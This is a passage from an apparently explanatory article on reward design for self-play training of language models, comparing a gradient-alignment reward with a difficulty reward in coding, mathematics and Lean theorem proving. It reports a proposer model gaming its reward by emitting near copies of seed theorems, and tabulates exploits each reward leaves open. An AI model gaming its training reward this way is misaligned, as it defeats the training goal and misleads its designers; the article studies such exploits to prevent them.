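The reward is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the reward is positive, a small training step on the task should also help with the reference problems. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents the proposer from raising its reward just by making g larger. In a comparison of single runs, leaving out this division lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics.

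In the main coding experiment, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Average accuracy was 58.4% in coding, compared with 56.9% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, and 50.4% in mathematics, compared with 47.7%. Each figure is an average of three runs. The coding gain of 1.5 points is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the mathematics gain of 2.7 points is only 1.5 times and could be luck.

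Part of gradient alignment's lead also comes from using more computation. A full run with the difficulty reward takes 71 GPU-hours. After 69 GPU-hours, gradient alignment was ahead by 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, but after 40 it was behind in both.

The proposer exploited the reward when *CompassPlay* applied it to theorem proving in Lean. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and the reference gradient came from the seed's proof. A copy of the seed has almost the same gradient, so it earns nearly the maximum reward. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of their seeds. With the difficulty reward, the share of near copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. An earlier check of the copying proposer's theorems found that 77.5% differed from their seeds only in names and spacing.

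The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap between the words and symbols of the two theorems, so an overlap of 0.9 cuts the reward to a tenth. Copying then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.

With this change, the solver took 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as the solver trained with the difficulty reward had proved by the end of its run. Its own final total was only slightly higher, at 2,031 of 3,323 theorems compared with 2,010. Each method had only one run, so even this lead is uncertain. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradient seems to contribute something. Surprisingly, the solver whose proposer copied its seeds proved about three more theorems on average than the one trained with the difficulty reward, so the copying may have done little harm.

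A proposer could also exploit the overlap measure by restating the same theorem in different terms. A check at iteration 40 found that only 1% of the theorems were simple renamings, but it would have missed a more thorough rewording.

### Which exploits disappear?

The table shows each reward for the task that randomly passes half of all attempts. The disagreement reward depends on the answers themselves, so its entry is for a question with no clear answer.

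| Basis of the reward | What the random task earns | What a proposer could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | The maximum | Randomness and ambiguity |
| p(1 − p) | The maximum | Randomness and ambiguity |
| Exact regret | Nothing, if nobody could predict the outcome | Hidden information, if the "best" result assumes knowing it |
| Regret estimated from the solver's successes | About half the maximum | Randomness and ambiguity |
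| Disagreement | Up to the maximum | Questions with no clear answer |
| Measured learning | Nothing on average | Copies of reference problems, and bad problems in good groups |
| Gradient alignment | Probably little | Copies of reference problems |

No formula based only on the pass rate can remove the exploit, because a random task and a useful one can have the same pass rate. A different formula only changes the pass rate the proposer should aim for. Rewarding measured learning removes the exploit in principle, and rewarding gradient alignment probably does too, but both give the proposer a reason to imitate the reference problems. Imitation is easier to prevent, because the designer can keep those problems hidden and replace them regularly.

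Nobody appears to have tested gradient alignment by planting random tasks among useful ones. *CompassPlay* kept Absolute Zero's program checks and gave no alignment reward for tasks the solver always or never solved, so its results don't show that a better reward can replace checks on the tasks.
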